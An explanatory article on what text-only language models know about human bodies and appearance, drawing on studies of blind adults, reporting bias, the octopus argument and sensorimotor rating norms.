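# How AI systems that cannot see people represent them, and what their training data contributes

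## What it means for a system never to have seen a person

A large language model is a computer program that generates text one fragment at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Much of that writing concerns people, so a language model can answer questions about how many bones are in a hand, where a wristwatch goes and what a widow might want to hear at a funeral. Some of the models that do this have never processed a photograph, a recording or any other direct trace of a human being. Other AI systems have learned from large collections of photographs from which developers had removed the people. Researchers have used both kinds of system to study what a machine can represent about human beings without such evidence, and which parts of its training data make up for the lack. In this literature, a representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a model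 encodes something. Researchers study it through the model's outputs or by measuring the activity itself.

"Never having seen a person" can mean two things. A system is deprived in training if its training data contained no direct sensory records of people, or if its developers removed them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is an example because it learned from text. A system is deprived in use if it receives only text about the person it is dealing with, regardless of its training data. For example, a chatbot trained on millions of photographs may encode a good deal about what backs look like, but when it answers a typed question about back pain, it cannot see the user's back.

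The difference matters when looking for the cause of a mistake. If a model gives the thumb an extra joint, the training data are a reasonable place to look. If it misjudges the age of the person typing, more training photographs would have helped little, because the model lacked a fact about one individual.

### Which current models learn from text alone

Most leading models in 2026 are multimodal, meaning they learned from text together with images, and sometimes sound or video. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models all accept pictures. Text-only models, which learn from text and code, are now the exception, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a well-documented one. DeepSeek's model card lists its modality as text. NVIDIA's documentation for the August 2026 version also lists the training data as text, with more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). SemiAnalysis, a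 firm that follows the AI industry, lists V4-Pro as taking in and producing only text, but notes that an experimental version of the smaller V4-Flash, in the same family, accepts images.

Outsiders mostly have to take the developer's word for all this; NVIDIA's page describes how the training data was collected as "undisclosed". A text-only model has no direct visual record to learn from, but its corpus still includes text that derives from sight. Sighted people wrote most of it, and some of the picture captions now on the web presumably come from multimodal models.

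### How predicting the next word can store facts about people

The first and by far the largest stage of training a language model is pretraining, when the model learns general patterns from its data. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. DeepSeek's engineers pretrained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, according to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). They then fine-tuned separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, improved each by rewarding successful outputs, and trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists had learned. A text-only model probably gets most of its information about bodies and faces from pretraining, because that stage includes nearly all of its training text.

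Given the unfinished sentence "She raised the cup to her", the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program looks up the word that came next in the original, say "lips", and computes a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that word. The penalty is 1.61 if *p* was 0.2 and 0.22 if *p* was 0.8. The program then shifts the model's adjustable numbers, called parameters, slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and goes on to other passages. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters.

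This procedure can teach a model facts about the body that no step enters directly, because the same parameters have to serve every passage. Later passages tend to undo a setting that helps with only one sentence, so the settings that last are largely those that help with many. These settings reflect regularities such as that cups go to mouths, that hands do the lifting, and that the elbow lies between the shoulder and the wrist. A model that had the elbow in the wrong place would make worse predictions in surgical notes, tennis manuals and accounts of fights. Models learn about behaviour in the same way. After an insult, writers report a retort or a silence far more often than an unrelated change of subject, so a model that encodes something about insults will predict the next line better than one that does not.

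Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, give the general reason why this might work. Human concepts generated the text, so the text holds clues to those concepts, much as the moon's movements hold clues to the gravity that produced them. The paper also draws an analogy with a mathematical result: a one-dimensional record of a system that moves in several dimensions is sometimes enough to reconstruct the geometry of the whole motion. Text would be a similarly partial record of how people use their concepts. Piantadosi and Hill claim only that some properties of the original are plausibly recoverable. Reconstruction depends on the hidden dimensions affecting the recorded one, so if some feature of human faces never influences what anybody writes, a model cannot recover it by predicting text.

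### How human appearance gets into writing, and what stays out

Many physical features influence what people write. People describe them directly in missing-person notices, medical notes and travellers' letters. Anatomy texts state which part attaches to which, and on what side. Captions describe particular pictures, but they usually name the contents ("a man on a bicycle") without saying what they look like. Measurements appear in clothing charts, growth tables and guides to the height of kitchen counters. Fiction mentions blushes, limps and raised eyebrows, though how often it does so depends more on the plot than on how common they are in life. Some drawings are also stored as text. In a vector graphics file, a head may be a circle with a stated centre and radius, sometimes labelled "head", which matters when researchers ask a text-only model to draw.

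All these routes convey faces poorly. In *Language models and the ineffable*, Sean Trott, who tests language models on psychological tasks, writes that he has never read a description of a face that really fits, unless it compared the face to that of someone he already knew. Such a comparison does little to help a reader who has seen neither face.

A further distortion, reporting bias, affects even the things that words convey easily. It is the gap between how often things happen or exist and how often people write about them. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) measured it in a collection of word sequences that Google had drawn from about a trillion words of web text. They counted body parts after "his", "her", "my" or "your". "Head" appeared 18,907,427 times and "gallbladder" 17,419 times, a ratio of more than a thousand to one, although nearly everybody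 has one of each. Mentions of hair colour, a visible trait, are skewed too. Brown hair had 594,997 mentions and red hair 382,989, which greatly overstates the share of redheads. The bias arises partly because speakers try to be informative and leave out what the listener can take for granted, so they mention that a man has one leg but not that he has two.

Gordon and Van Durme considered systems that extracted claims from text and treated frequent claims as more likely to be true. The bias is a serious problem for such systems. It affects a model that predicts the next word somewhat less, because the model learns from every sentence, not only from assertions, and sentences about other things often imply obvious facts. Gordon and Van Durme give the example "Both my legs hurt", which suggests how many legs people normally have without stating it. The bias is still a problem for facts that nobody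 has reason to state, deny or presuppose.

### The octopus on the cable

The argument so far has been about information, but many critics think the deeper problem is a lack of grounding. Grounding is a link between a word or symbol and the thing it stands for, made through perception or action. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the problem in 1990, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) retells it with the example of someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more Chinese words.

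*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) turned this into a story about language models. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and has never observed anything on the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, O replies with the sort of compliment B used to give, and A may read it charitably and accept it as an answer. Then a bear attacks A, who has two sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O cannot help, because it has encountered "bear" and "stick" only as patterns in the messages.

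Bender and Koller base the story on a definition of meaning as a relation *M*, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is the communicative intent a speaker can use it to convey. Understanding means getting from *e* to *i*. They argue that the relation cannot be learned from training text, because intents concern things outside language and the text contains only the *e* side of the pairs. More text would not help, they say, because people keep forming new intents about a changing world. GPT-2, an early text-only model, produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it A's question about the bear.

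The octopus argument makes two claims, which have held up differently over time. The first is a prediction that the octopus will eventually give itself away in conversation. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) replies with an octopus whose cable carries two decades of the world's web traffic. That octopus would have come across plenty of advice on bears, and GPT-2's reply is little evidence of what it would say. The second claim is that whatever the octopus learns will not be meaning, and this does not depend on how well it performs. As *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out, if meaning is by definition a relation to something outside language, the conclusion holds even for a system with a rich and well-structured internal model of the world, provided that it built the model from language alone.

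Opponents accordingly dispute the definition. Piantadosi and Hill deny that reference, the connection of a word to objects, fixes its meaning. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or exist only online. It is a stamp because of its role in payment, letters and delivery, and text is full of such relations. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) similarly argues that the octopus thought experiment is most persuasive to readers who assume that only causal or informational contact with the world can give a representation its content. Readers who allow that content could come partly from a matching structure have less reason to be persuaded.

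For the representation of people, the opponents' concessions matter more than their objections. *The Singleton Fallacy* grants that the octopus could not recognise a bear if it met one. Piantadosi and Hill grant that it lacks "some aspects of conceptual role like physical appearance", and physical appearance is a large part of what there is to know about a human being. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes the loss more exactly, treating a word as an index into a codebook that a community shares. Text contains the indices and the relations among them, from which a model can work out which entries are alike and how they combine. The perceptual content of an entry is in the receiver, and a model without sensors has to infer it from the neighbouring entries. It can still learn quite a lot about appearance this way. Words convey well that ears sit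 at the sides of the head, roughly level with the eyes, because that is a relation, but they convey less well what an ear looks like.

### Three senses of accuracy

Such a model can get people right in three senses. It can state correct facts about them. It can have an internal structure that resembles the human one, so that things people find alike lie close together in the model too. Or it can perform a task that involves people, such as steering a human figure or predicting a choice. A model can succeed in one sense and fail in another. For example, a program that correctly reports the range of a knee joint may still fail to keep a simulated walker upright.

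Facts are the easiest to check. Structure is harder, and researchers often use an image-trained model as a stand-in for human sight. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) compared Qwen3 models, which had learned only from text, with a vision model that had learned only from images. They took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, gave the captions to the text model and the pictures to the vision model, and listed each item's nearest neighbours in both. The score was the average share of neighbours that the two lists had in common. It rose when the largest text-only model was told to imagine seeing what the caption described and to write on from there. The increase depended on sensory words, and the score fell when the researchers replaced them with neutral ones. The gain in performance was smaller. When a text-only model answered yes-or-no questions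 about pictures from captions alone, an instruction to imagine the scene raised its score from 64.78 to 67.14. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) sets resemblances between text-trained and image-trained models against the octopus argument.

Researchers also use probes, which are small classifiers or similar models trained on a model's internal activations to test what information they contain. In *Probing Contextual Language Models for Common Ground with Visual Representations*, Ilharco, Zellers and colleagues (2020) trained a probe to predict matching image features from a text-only model's representation of a noun in a caption. They then tested it on kinds of object that were not in its training data. Its first choice was an image of the right kind 84 to 90 per cent of the time, against about 3 per cent for a control probe trained on deliberately mismatched pairs. Finding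 the particular image that the caption described was much harder. With BERT, a text-only model from 2018, the right image was among the top five choices 36 per cent of the time. Text seems to convey the kind of object far more reliably than the particular object. But the probe was trained on image features, so it supplied the link between words and pictures that the language model lacked. The result shows only that the activations contain information a probe can use to make that link.

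Most tests of text-only models use neither instrument. They ask questions and mark answers in words, which Trott considers a problem in principle. To write the test, the researcher must express the ability in language, and a model could in principle learn anything that language can express from language alone, perhaps by a route that no human uses. It could even have memorised the answers. Such tests also leave out any ability that cannot be put into words. Trott recommends varying the questions to catch shortcuts, but he does not think this solves the problem. Successes and failures are therefore unequal as evidence. A correct answer from a text-only model at least shows that the task does not require senses, but a wrong answer could mean that the model lacked either the senses or just enough of the right text.

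## What people blind from birth and text-only models know about appearance

People blind from birth have heard a great deal of sighted people's talk without ever seeing what it describes, so studying them helps researchers tell whether a mistake about appearance comes from missing senses or from missing text. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) chose to test knowledge of animals because an animal's size, shape, texture and colour are typical of its kind and fairly stable, and because few blind people have touched animals such as rhinoceroses.

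### Sorting animals by name

The study compared 20 adults blind from birth with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. Participants read animal names on cards, in Braille or in print. They ranked 13 animals by size and 15 by height, and sorted 30 into as many piles as they liked, once each by shape, skin texture and colour. For every pair of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that put the two in the same pile, then correlated the blind group's shares with the sighted group's. The correlation was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for colour, where 1 would mean that both groups ranked all the pairs in the same order.

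Group averages overstate how closely individual blind participants agreed with sighted people. The two groups' average size rankings were nearly identical, but a typical blind participant gave only 50 per cent of the animals the same rank as a reference group of sighted people online, compared with 81 per cent for a typical sighted participant. For height, the figures were 30 and 62 per cent. The differences were mostly in finer distinctions. Both groups ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows, but only the sighted participants consistently ranked bears above cows. In the colour task, the sighted participants made a white pile (polar bear, sheep, swan) and a pink one (pig, flamingo), while the blind participants' piles didn't show these groupings.

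### Remembered descriptions or inference from kind

One explanation of what blind people know, which goes back to John Locke, is that they remember what sighted people tell them, for instance that marigolds are yellow. If so, they should agree best with the sighted about whatever is easiest to put into words. Kim and colleagues measured this from the labels that sighted participants gave their piles, using Simpson's Diversity Index:

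*D* = Σ *n*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1)

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of times participants used word *i* for an animal, and *N* is the total number of words they used. *D* is the chance that two words drawn at random from those *N* words are the same. Ten uses of "white" give 1, while five of "white" and five of "pale" give 0.44. *D* averaged 0.47 for colour, 0.17 for texture and 0.11 for shape. Colour was therefore the easiest feature to describe, but blind and sighted people agreed on it least, which is the opposite of the prediction.

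Kim and colleagues favour another explanation, that blind people infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that robins are birds can work out that they have wings and feathers. The blind participants' answers fit this account well. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, 65 per cent of sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63 per cent of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. They were also more likely than sighted participants to say that sharks have scales (55 against 20 per cent), which is correct, although the scales are too fine to see easily. Even when sorting animals by colour, blind participants grouped them slightly by evolutionary relationship (a correlation of 0.21), which sighted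 participants did not (0.03). *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports a related pattern, in which blind participants tended to rate pairs of birds as more alike than sighted participants did.

But the argument against memory has a gap, because it assumes that people often say what is easy to say. Kim and colleagues conceded that people might talk less about animals' colours, but knew of no evidence for it. In *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) analysed a text corpus to address this point, and argued that sighted people's language is of little help with animals' typical colours. Reporting bias would have this effect, since a speaker who mentions a polar bear has little reason to add that it was white. Blind people cannot remember descriptions they never heard,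 so the colour result is only weak evidence against memory. The belief that hippos have fur is better evidence for inference, because presumably nobody had told the participants that.

Locke had another explanation for why blind people know less about colour than about shape. A blind person has touched round things, so "round" connects to an experience, whereas "white" connects only to other words. Kim and colleagues could not rule this out, but they point to earlier studies in which blind adults knew that red and orange are alike and that both differ from blue and green. Blind people evidently learn something about colour, but they often don't know the colour of a particular animal.

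### When colour has a reason

If blind people infer appearance, they should do better with colours that follow from something else they know. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, using objects whose colour matters to their use. In an early presentation of the work, Yazzolino, Aheimer and colleagues described asking 20 blind and 20 sighted adults for the colours of natural things, such as bananas, and of manufactured ones. Blind and sighted people agreed that two stop signs are more likely to share a colour than two cars. According to Barratt's article on the study in the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, blind participants made such inferences even about invented objects, knowing only their category. They did less well with specific colours that they could not infer this way. In one study from this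 line of work, all the sighted participants but only half of the blind ones called bananas yellow and polar bears white.

*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), by Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, describes a later experiment in which 19 adults blind from birth and 59 sighted adults judged how many colours objects have. The 60 objects came in 30 pairs of similar shape, only one of which benefits from many colours, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and mild painkillers. Individual blind participants' answers had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. Both groups gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them, by the same margin. Separate ratings of how much an object's colours help it do its job predicted the blind participants'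 answers (0.82) about as well as the sighted participants' (0.84). The participants' reasons differed. For example, a sighted person said that the fairy tale books at home were colourful, while a blind person said that such books are for children and that colours catch their attention.

The results show that someone can work out a fact about appearance that they have neither seen nor heard stated, if they understand its cause. The results do not show where that understanding came from, though for blind people it very probably came at least partly from language.

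### The information in word statistics

Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan replied to the 2019 animal study using a much simpler learner, a program that gives each word a list of numbers, called a word vector, based on the words that tend to occur near it. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors, and the distance between two vectors stands in for a judgement. If "shark" is closer to "skin" than to "feathers", the program counts as choosing skin. According to Shi's *What Transformers Might Know About the Physical World* (2021), these distances correlated significantly with human judgements of animals' shape, texture and colour.

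That seems to contradict Ostarek and colleagues on colour, but both findings could be right. A slight tendency across many animals can produce a significant correlation, yet may be too weak to predict the colour of a given animal. The reply shows that the information is in the text, but a learner could get it from there through either memory or inference.

Shi, in an undergraduate thesis at Emory University, tested what T5 had learned about animals' size and weight. T5 is a family of text-only models from 2020 that learned by filling gaps in web text. The models tested had between 60 million and 11 billion parameters, so even the largest is very small compared with current models. Shi gave T5 sentences such as "A cat is ___ than a bear" and computed the penalty for the word "smaller", using the same kind of penalty that is used in training. Shi counted the result as correct if the penalty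 was lower for this sentence than for the version with the animals swapped. The pairs were drawn from fifteen animals, from mosquito to elephant. The smallest model did no better than chance on size or weight, while the 770-million and 11-billion-parameter models did far better than chance on both.

Shape and colour needed a different test. For shape, Shi computed the penalty for 13 adjectives, such as "long" and "curved", with each of the 30 animals from the card task, then used the results to group the animals into eight clusters. These clusters overlapped with people's own groups by 70 per cent, compared with about 40 per cent expected by chance. For colour, the overlap was 60 per cent. The published version, *What Transformers Might Know About the Physical World*, states in its abstract that T5's knowledge of size, weight and shape aligns well with people's but its knowledge of colour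 does not. The thesis supports a weaker claim, because 60 per cent is still above chance and, with 30 animals, the gap between shape and colour amounts to three animals. The colour test also used only six adjectives, and "pink" was not among them, although the animals included pigs and flamingos.

The success with size also needs qualifying, because the larger of two animals is nearly always the heavier, and a model could pass without distinguishing size from weight. Shi therefore wrote 15 pairs in which size and weight conflict, such as a balloon and a brick or a leaf and a magnet. The largest T5 model scored above chance on weight but significantly below chance on size, so it tended to rank the heavier object as larger. Shi concludes that the model's answers about size depended partly on weight. Fifteen pairs is a small sample, but the result suggests that when two properties rise together,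 a test of one may partly measure the other.

Shi also argues that T5 must have inferred what it knew, since a model that merely retrieved statements should have done best on colour. The study of blind people used the same argument, and reporting bias weakens both in the same way. If writers seldom mention an animal's usual colour, a model that retrieves statements will also do poorly on colour.

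### How newer models deal with colour

Reporting bias can mislead as well as leave gaps. People are more likely to mention a banana's colour when it is green, so the colour that text names most often may be the wrong one. Hauptman and colleagues report, from *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025), that smaller language models sometimes answered "green" for a banana, while blind people did not. Larger models mostly avoid this mistake. GPT-4, released in 2023, answered "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls. The most likely reason is the amount of text, since a large enough corpus will include even obvious facts many times, and a large model can retain what a person would forget.

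It is uncertain whether GPT-4 counts as a text-only model. Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used as trained exclusively on text, but Chen, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Roles of Language and Vision in Learning from Limited Data*, note that OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 on images as well. In Hauptman and colleagues' study, it received only the names of the objects. Its estimates of how many colours an object has correlated at 0.50 with those of both blind and sighted people. For the differences within pairs, such as a fairy tale book and a manual, its estimates correlated more strongly with those of blind people (0.60) than with those of sighted people (0.23, which could be chance). This would be expected if both blind people and GPT-4 relied on language, though Hauptman and colleagues conclude that they learn from it in partly different ways. GPT-4's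 explanations reveal little about how it made its estimates. Its explanation of the manual's colours began "Most I've seen", a phrase that fits the sighted people who wrote its training text.

Chen and colleagues showed how much a category's name can help a model classify pictures it cannot see. They had GPT-4 sort photographs into 86 categories from the tags that people had attached to them online. With three labelled examples per category, it was right 69.8 per cent of the time, compared with 90.1 per cent for a version that saw the pictures. When the researchers replaced the category names with invented words, the score fell to 37.0 per cent. The model still had the tags and examples, but it could no longer connect them with what it had learned about crabs or necklaces.

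Predicting how alike two colours look to people is a different task from knowing which colour belongs to which animal, so language models can do well at it despite T5's trouble with colour. The title of a 2024 study by Marjieh and colleagues states that large language models predict human sensory judgements across six modalities. Chen and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that study, describe the models as purely text-based and the match with people as good in areas such as taste, colour and timbre. There are few basic colours, and writers constantly relate them to one another, whereas each animal's colour is a separate fact. Blind adults also know more about how colours relate to one another than about which animal has which colour.

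*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 models, some text-only and some trained with images. On one part of the test, 1,400 multiple-choice questions about the senses, the best model, the multimodal Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69 per cent, against 86 per cent for people. Questions about colour were by then among the easier visual ones, and the models did worst where they had to imagine a shape turning or folding. In four pairs consisting of a text model and a version of it with vision added, the version with vision scored 2.3 points higher on average. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones, but the small gain from images still suggests that the models' trouble with space had less to do with missing pictures than with reasoning.

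### From animals to people

The experiments on blind people described so far, and the tests of T5 and GPT-4, all concern animals and objects. None asked about human height, proportions, faces or skin colour, so any conclusion about people is an inference. If the pattern carries over, a learner without sight should know best the features that humans share, such as two eyes, a nose between them and knees that bend one way, because these follow from being human. It should do worse at the differences between people, as the blind participants did with differences among land mammals. Hair and skin colour would be hard, like the polar bear's white, because the learner has to be told them or guess them from other facts about the person. A model that confuses size with weight, as T5 did, could also wrongly infer that a heavy person is tall.

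This forecast could be wrong because people talk about each other far more than they talk about rhinos. Kim and colleagues expect blind and sighted people to share more knowledge of familiar things. An earlier study found that Kelli, a blind four-year-old, knew that her dog was golden and that milk was white.

In *Lexical References to Sensory Modalities in Verbal Descriptions of People and Objects*, Chauvey, Hatwell and colleagues (2012) asked adults blind from birth, adults who had lost their sight later and blindfolded sighted adults to describe their mothers and fathers aloud. The study compared how much each group's descriptions referred to each sense, but did not assess whether they were accurate. Earlier research had found that people blind from birth often use visual terms, a habit known as verbalism. A fluent description of a parent's looks is therefore weak evidence that the speaker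 knows what the parent looks like, and the same caution applies to a language model's description of a face.

For models, the most direct evidence on human bodies comes from Yang and colleagues, whose test includes 200 questions about posture and movement. One asks whether the elbows are higher or lower than the hips when a person stands with their hands behind their back (they are higher). People answered 90 per cent of the body questions correctly. GPT-4o mini, a multimodal model, got 48 per cent right on a sample of them, and 65 per cent after fine-tuning on other questions from the test. Across all the models, only the questions about rotating letters and numbers were harder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the knee moves closer to the hip when the leg whips, although the thigh bone keeps the two joints at a nearly constant distance. Both models had learned from images, so a lack of pictures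 cannot fully explain their errors.

One large limit of the comparison between blind people and text-only models is that a person blind from birth has touch, hearing and a body. This matters most when the subject is people. A blind person can locate the elbow by bending an arm and learn what a nose is like by touching their own. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* examines how far touch makes up for sight in the meanings of words. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind participants gestured less often than sighted ones when asked to convey animals or things too large to handle, but equally often for things that people pick up and use. The human body is familiar to a blind person in much the same way as a thing they can handle, whereas a text-only model has only words for the body, just as it does for large animals.

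## How text-only models rate the senses and the body

Psychologists often study the bodily side of a word's meaning by asking people to rate, from 0 to 5, how strongly they experience it through a sense or a part of the body, such as "breakfast" through taste or "march" through leg movements. They call the averages of many people's ratings sensorimotor norms. These norms include smell, taste and movement as well as sight, and they cover thousands of words, compared with thirty animals in the card task with blind participants. The questions and answers are all text, so researchers can ask a language model the same questions.

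Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared model and human ratings of about 4,442 English words. The human ratings came from two existing collections. For the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated words on six senses (sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and interoception, the sense of the body's internal state) and five body parts (foot and leg, hand and arm, mouth and throat, torso, and the rest of the head). For the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated words on more general qualities. The study used seven of these, including how good or bad a word's meaning is, how exciting it is and how easy it is to imagine. Xu and colleagues call these seven "non-sensorimotor" because the questions don't refer to a sense or body part, but they accept that a quality such as excitement may still involve the body.

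The study used 2023 versions of four models. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 were text-only. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro had also learned from images, according to their developers' documents, although Hauptman and colleagues had described their version of GPT-4 as text-only. The researchers first asked how strongly the model experienced each word, but got the reply that it had no biological body, so they asked how strongly "human beings" experience the word instead. The ratings are therefore a model's estimate of what people would report, which makes them suitable for comparison with the norms but not evidence about any experience of the model's own.

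### Agreement on one quality at a time

The first measure is a rank correlation. For each quality, such as touch, the researchers ranked the words by average human rating and by the model's average rating, then correlated the two rankings. For how good or bad a word's meaning is, the correlation was 0.90 for GPT-3.5 and 0.93 for GPT-4. Correlations for the senses and body parts were significantly weaker in all four models. GPT-4, the best of them, reached 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for the hand and arm.

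People also disagree with each other, so a low correlation could reflect a vague question as much as a poor model. Xu and colleagues allowed for this by correlating each person's ratings with those of other individuals, and each model run's ratings with those of individual people. They then tested whether the models agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. They found no evidence of a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons for the general qualities, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for the body parts. The table gives these counts for each model.

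| Model | Learned from | General qualities (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Body parts (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The two models trained without images fell short on every sense and every body part, but so did Gemini, which was trained with images. GPT-4 accounted for all six successes outside the general qualities.

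"No evidence of a shortfall" is a weaker result than a match, because a small sample can hide a real difference. The researchers had 22,730 pairs of people for each general quality, but only 105 for each sense and 196 for each body part. This makes the overall decline more convincing, since the smaller samples should have produced more apparent successes for the senses and the body. The benchmark is also fairly lenient. A model whose answers are close to the group average will often agree with a given person better than another individual does, because individuals have quirks. GPT-4 exceeded the human benchmark in this way on sight and touch.

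### Comparing the whole pattern

A model can rank words correctly on every quality and still get the relations between the words wrong. The study's second measure, representational similarity analysis, tests those relations. It treats each word's ratings as coordinates, calculates the distance between every pair of words, and tests whether pairs that are far apart in a person's ratings are also far apart in the model's. The invented ratings below show how this works for three words and two body parts.

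| Word | Person: leg | Person: mouth | Model: leg | Model: mouth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| march | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| dance | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| whisper | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The person and the model put the words in the same order on both body parts, so the first measure would give a perfect 1 for each. For the second measure, the distance between two words is the square root of the summed squared differences. For the person, march and dance are √((5 − 4)² + (0 − 1)²) = 1.41 apart, march and whisper 6.40, and dance and whisper 5.00. For the model, the same three distances are 2.83, 4.24 and 1.41. Ranked from smallest to largest, the person's distances come out as 1, 3, 2 and the model's as 2, 3, 1. With *n* pairs of words and a difference *d* between the two ranks of each pair, the rank correlation is

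ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / *n*(*n*² − 1) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (3 × 8) = 0.5

The score is only 0.5 because the model puts dancing closer to whispering than to marching. In the real study, the researchers first put all the qualities on a common scale. They used only people who had rated at least 50 of the same words as the model, which gives at least 1,225 distances per person.

The results differed considerably between OpenAI's and Google's models. Xu and colleagues compare the categories using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual values. For the two OpenAI models together, similarity to people was only slightly lower for the senses than for the general qualities (*d* = −0.13), with the correlation falling by 0.01 to 0.03. It was much lower for body parts (*d* = −1.87), with the correlation falling by 0.20 to 0.22. For the two Google models, similarity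 was much lower for both the senses (*d* = −2.46) and body parts (*d* = −2.24) than for the general qualities. The steady decline the paper describes, from general qualities to senses to movement, therefore fits OpenAI's models better than Google's.

These effect sizes are hard to use as evidence about text-only models, because each combines a text-only model with one that had learned from images. In the person-by-person comparison, GPT-3.5 fell short on all six senses, so the figure of −0.13 does not show that it was nearly human on them. Some of the Google models' deficit may also come from trouble with the task, since PaLM 2 failed to return ratings for several lists in each run, leaving usable sensory ratings for 2,474 of the 4,442 words.

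Whether movement is the hardest area also depends on the measure. The study's representational similarity analysis compared models with people but had no benchmark for how well people agree with each other, and people seem to agree less about body parts. In *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (Chen, Parti and colleagues, 2026), a standard index of consistency between raters was 0.93 for sight, 0.78 for the torso and 0.70 for the head. When Xu and colleagues allowed for human disagreement, GPT-3.5 fell further short on the senses (by 1.25 to 2.79 units of *d*) than on the body parts (0.29 to 1.82), and it did worst on taste.

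### Whether images caused the improvement

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and Gemini better than PaLM 2, on most qualities connected with sight. Xu and colleagues suggest that learning from images was responsible, but the newer models also differed in size, training text and fine-tuning, in ways the companies have not fully disclosed.

The researchers could not retrain the models, so they compared how much each newer model had improved on each of 18 qualities. A generally better model should improve on all of them, while one that gained from pictures should improve most on those related to sight. They measured how closely each quality was related to sight by its correlation with sight in the human ratings, which was 0.69 for ease of imagining, 0.62 for concreteness, 0.02 for the torso and 0.01 for taste. These correlations accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5,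 but only 26 per cent for Gemini's gains over PaLM 2.

This makes a purely general improvement less likely, but it doesn't isolate images as the cause. The analysis has only 18 data points per company, and any other change that favoured concrete, easily imagined words would produce the same pattern. Images also don't easily explain the results for taste. In the person-by-person comparison, GPT-3.5 was 2.79 units below the human benchmark for taste and GPT-4 was only 0.05 below, even though taste has almost no relation to sight in people's ratings. Xu and colleagues call the analysis a pilot and acknowledge that secrecy about the models limits it, though elsewhere they describe visual input as "a major factor". They take DeepSeek-V3's performance, which was about as good as GPT-4's, as support for their general conclusion. But V3 is a text-only forerunner of V4-Pro, so the result also suggests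 that a model can reach GPT-4's level without images.

A fairer test would compare models that differ in little except vision. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) wasn't designed for this, but it includes two pairs that come close. In the study, 21 models rated 751 nouns on 14 qualities, five of them sensory. On the sensory qualities, ratings from the text-only Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters correlated with people's at 0.81, compared with 0.30 for the vision-language version of the same size. At 4 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.19. The models in each pair also had different later training, so these results aren't evidence that vision does harm, but they clearly don't show the gain one would expect from Xu and colleagues' explanation. A result for GPT-4o mini, a multimodal model, also casts doubt on that explanation. In *How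 Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026), the model's ratings for sight correlated with people's at −0.08, the lowest of all eleven senses and body parts.

Vision also brought little improvement on Yang and colleagues' multiple-choice questions about hearing, touch, taste and smell. The text-only version of Qwen2, with 72 billion parameters, answered 86 per cent correctly, compared with 88 per cent for both the version with vision and people. A text-only model can therefore answer questions such as which food is least bitter about as reliably as people do, even though other text-only models rate the strength of tastes badly.

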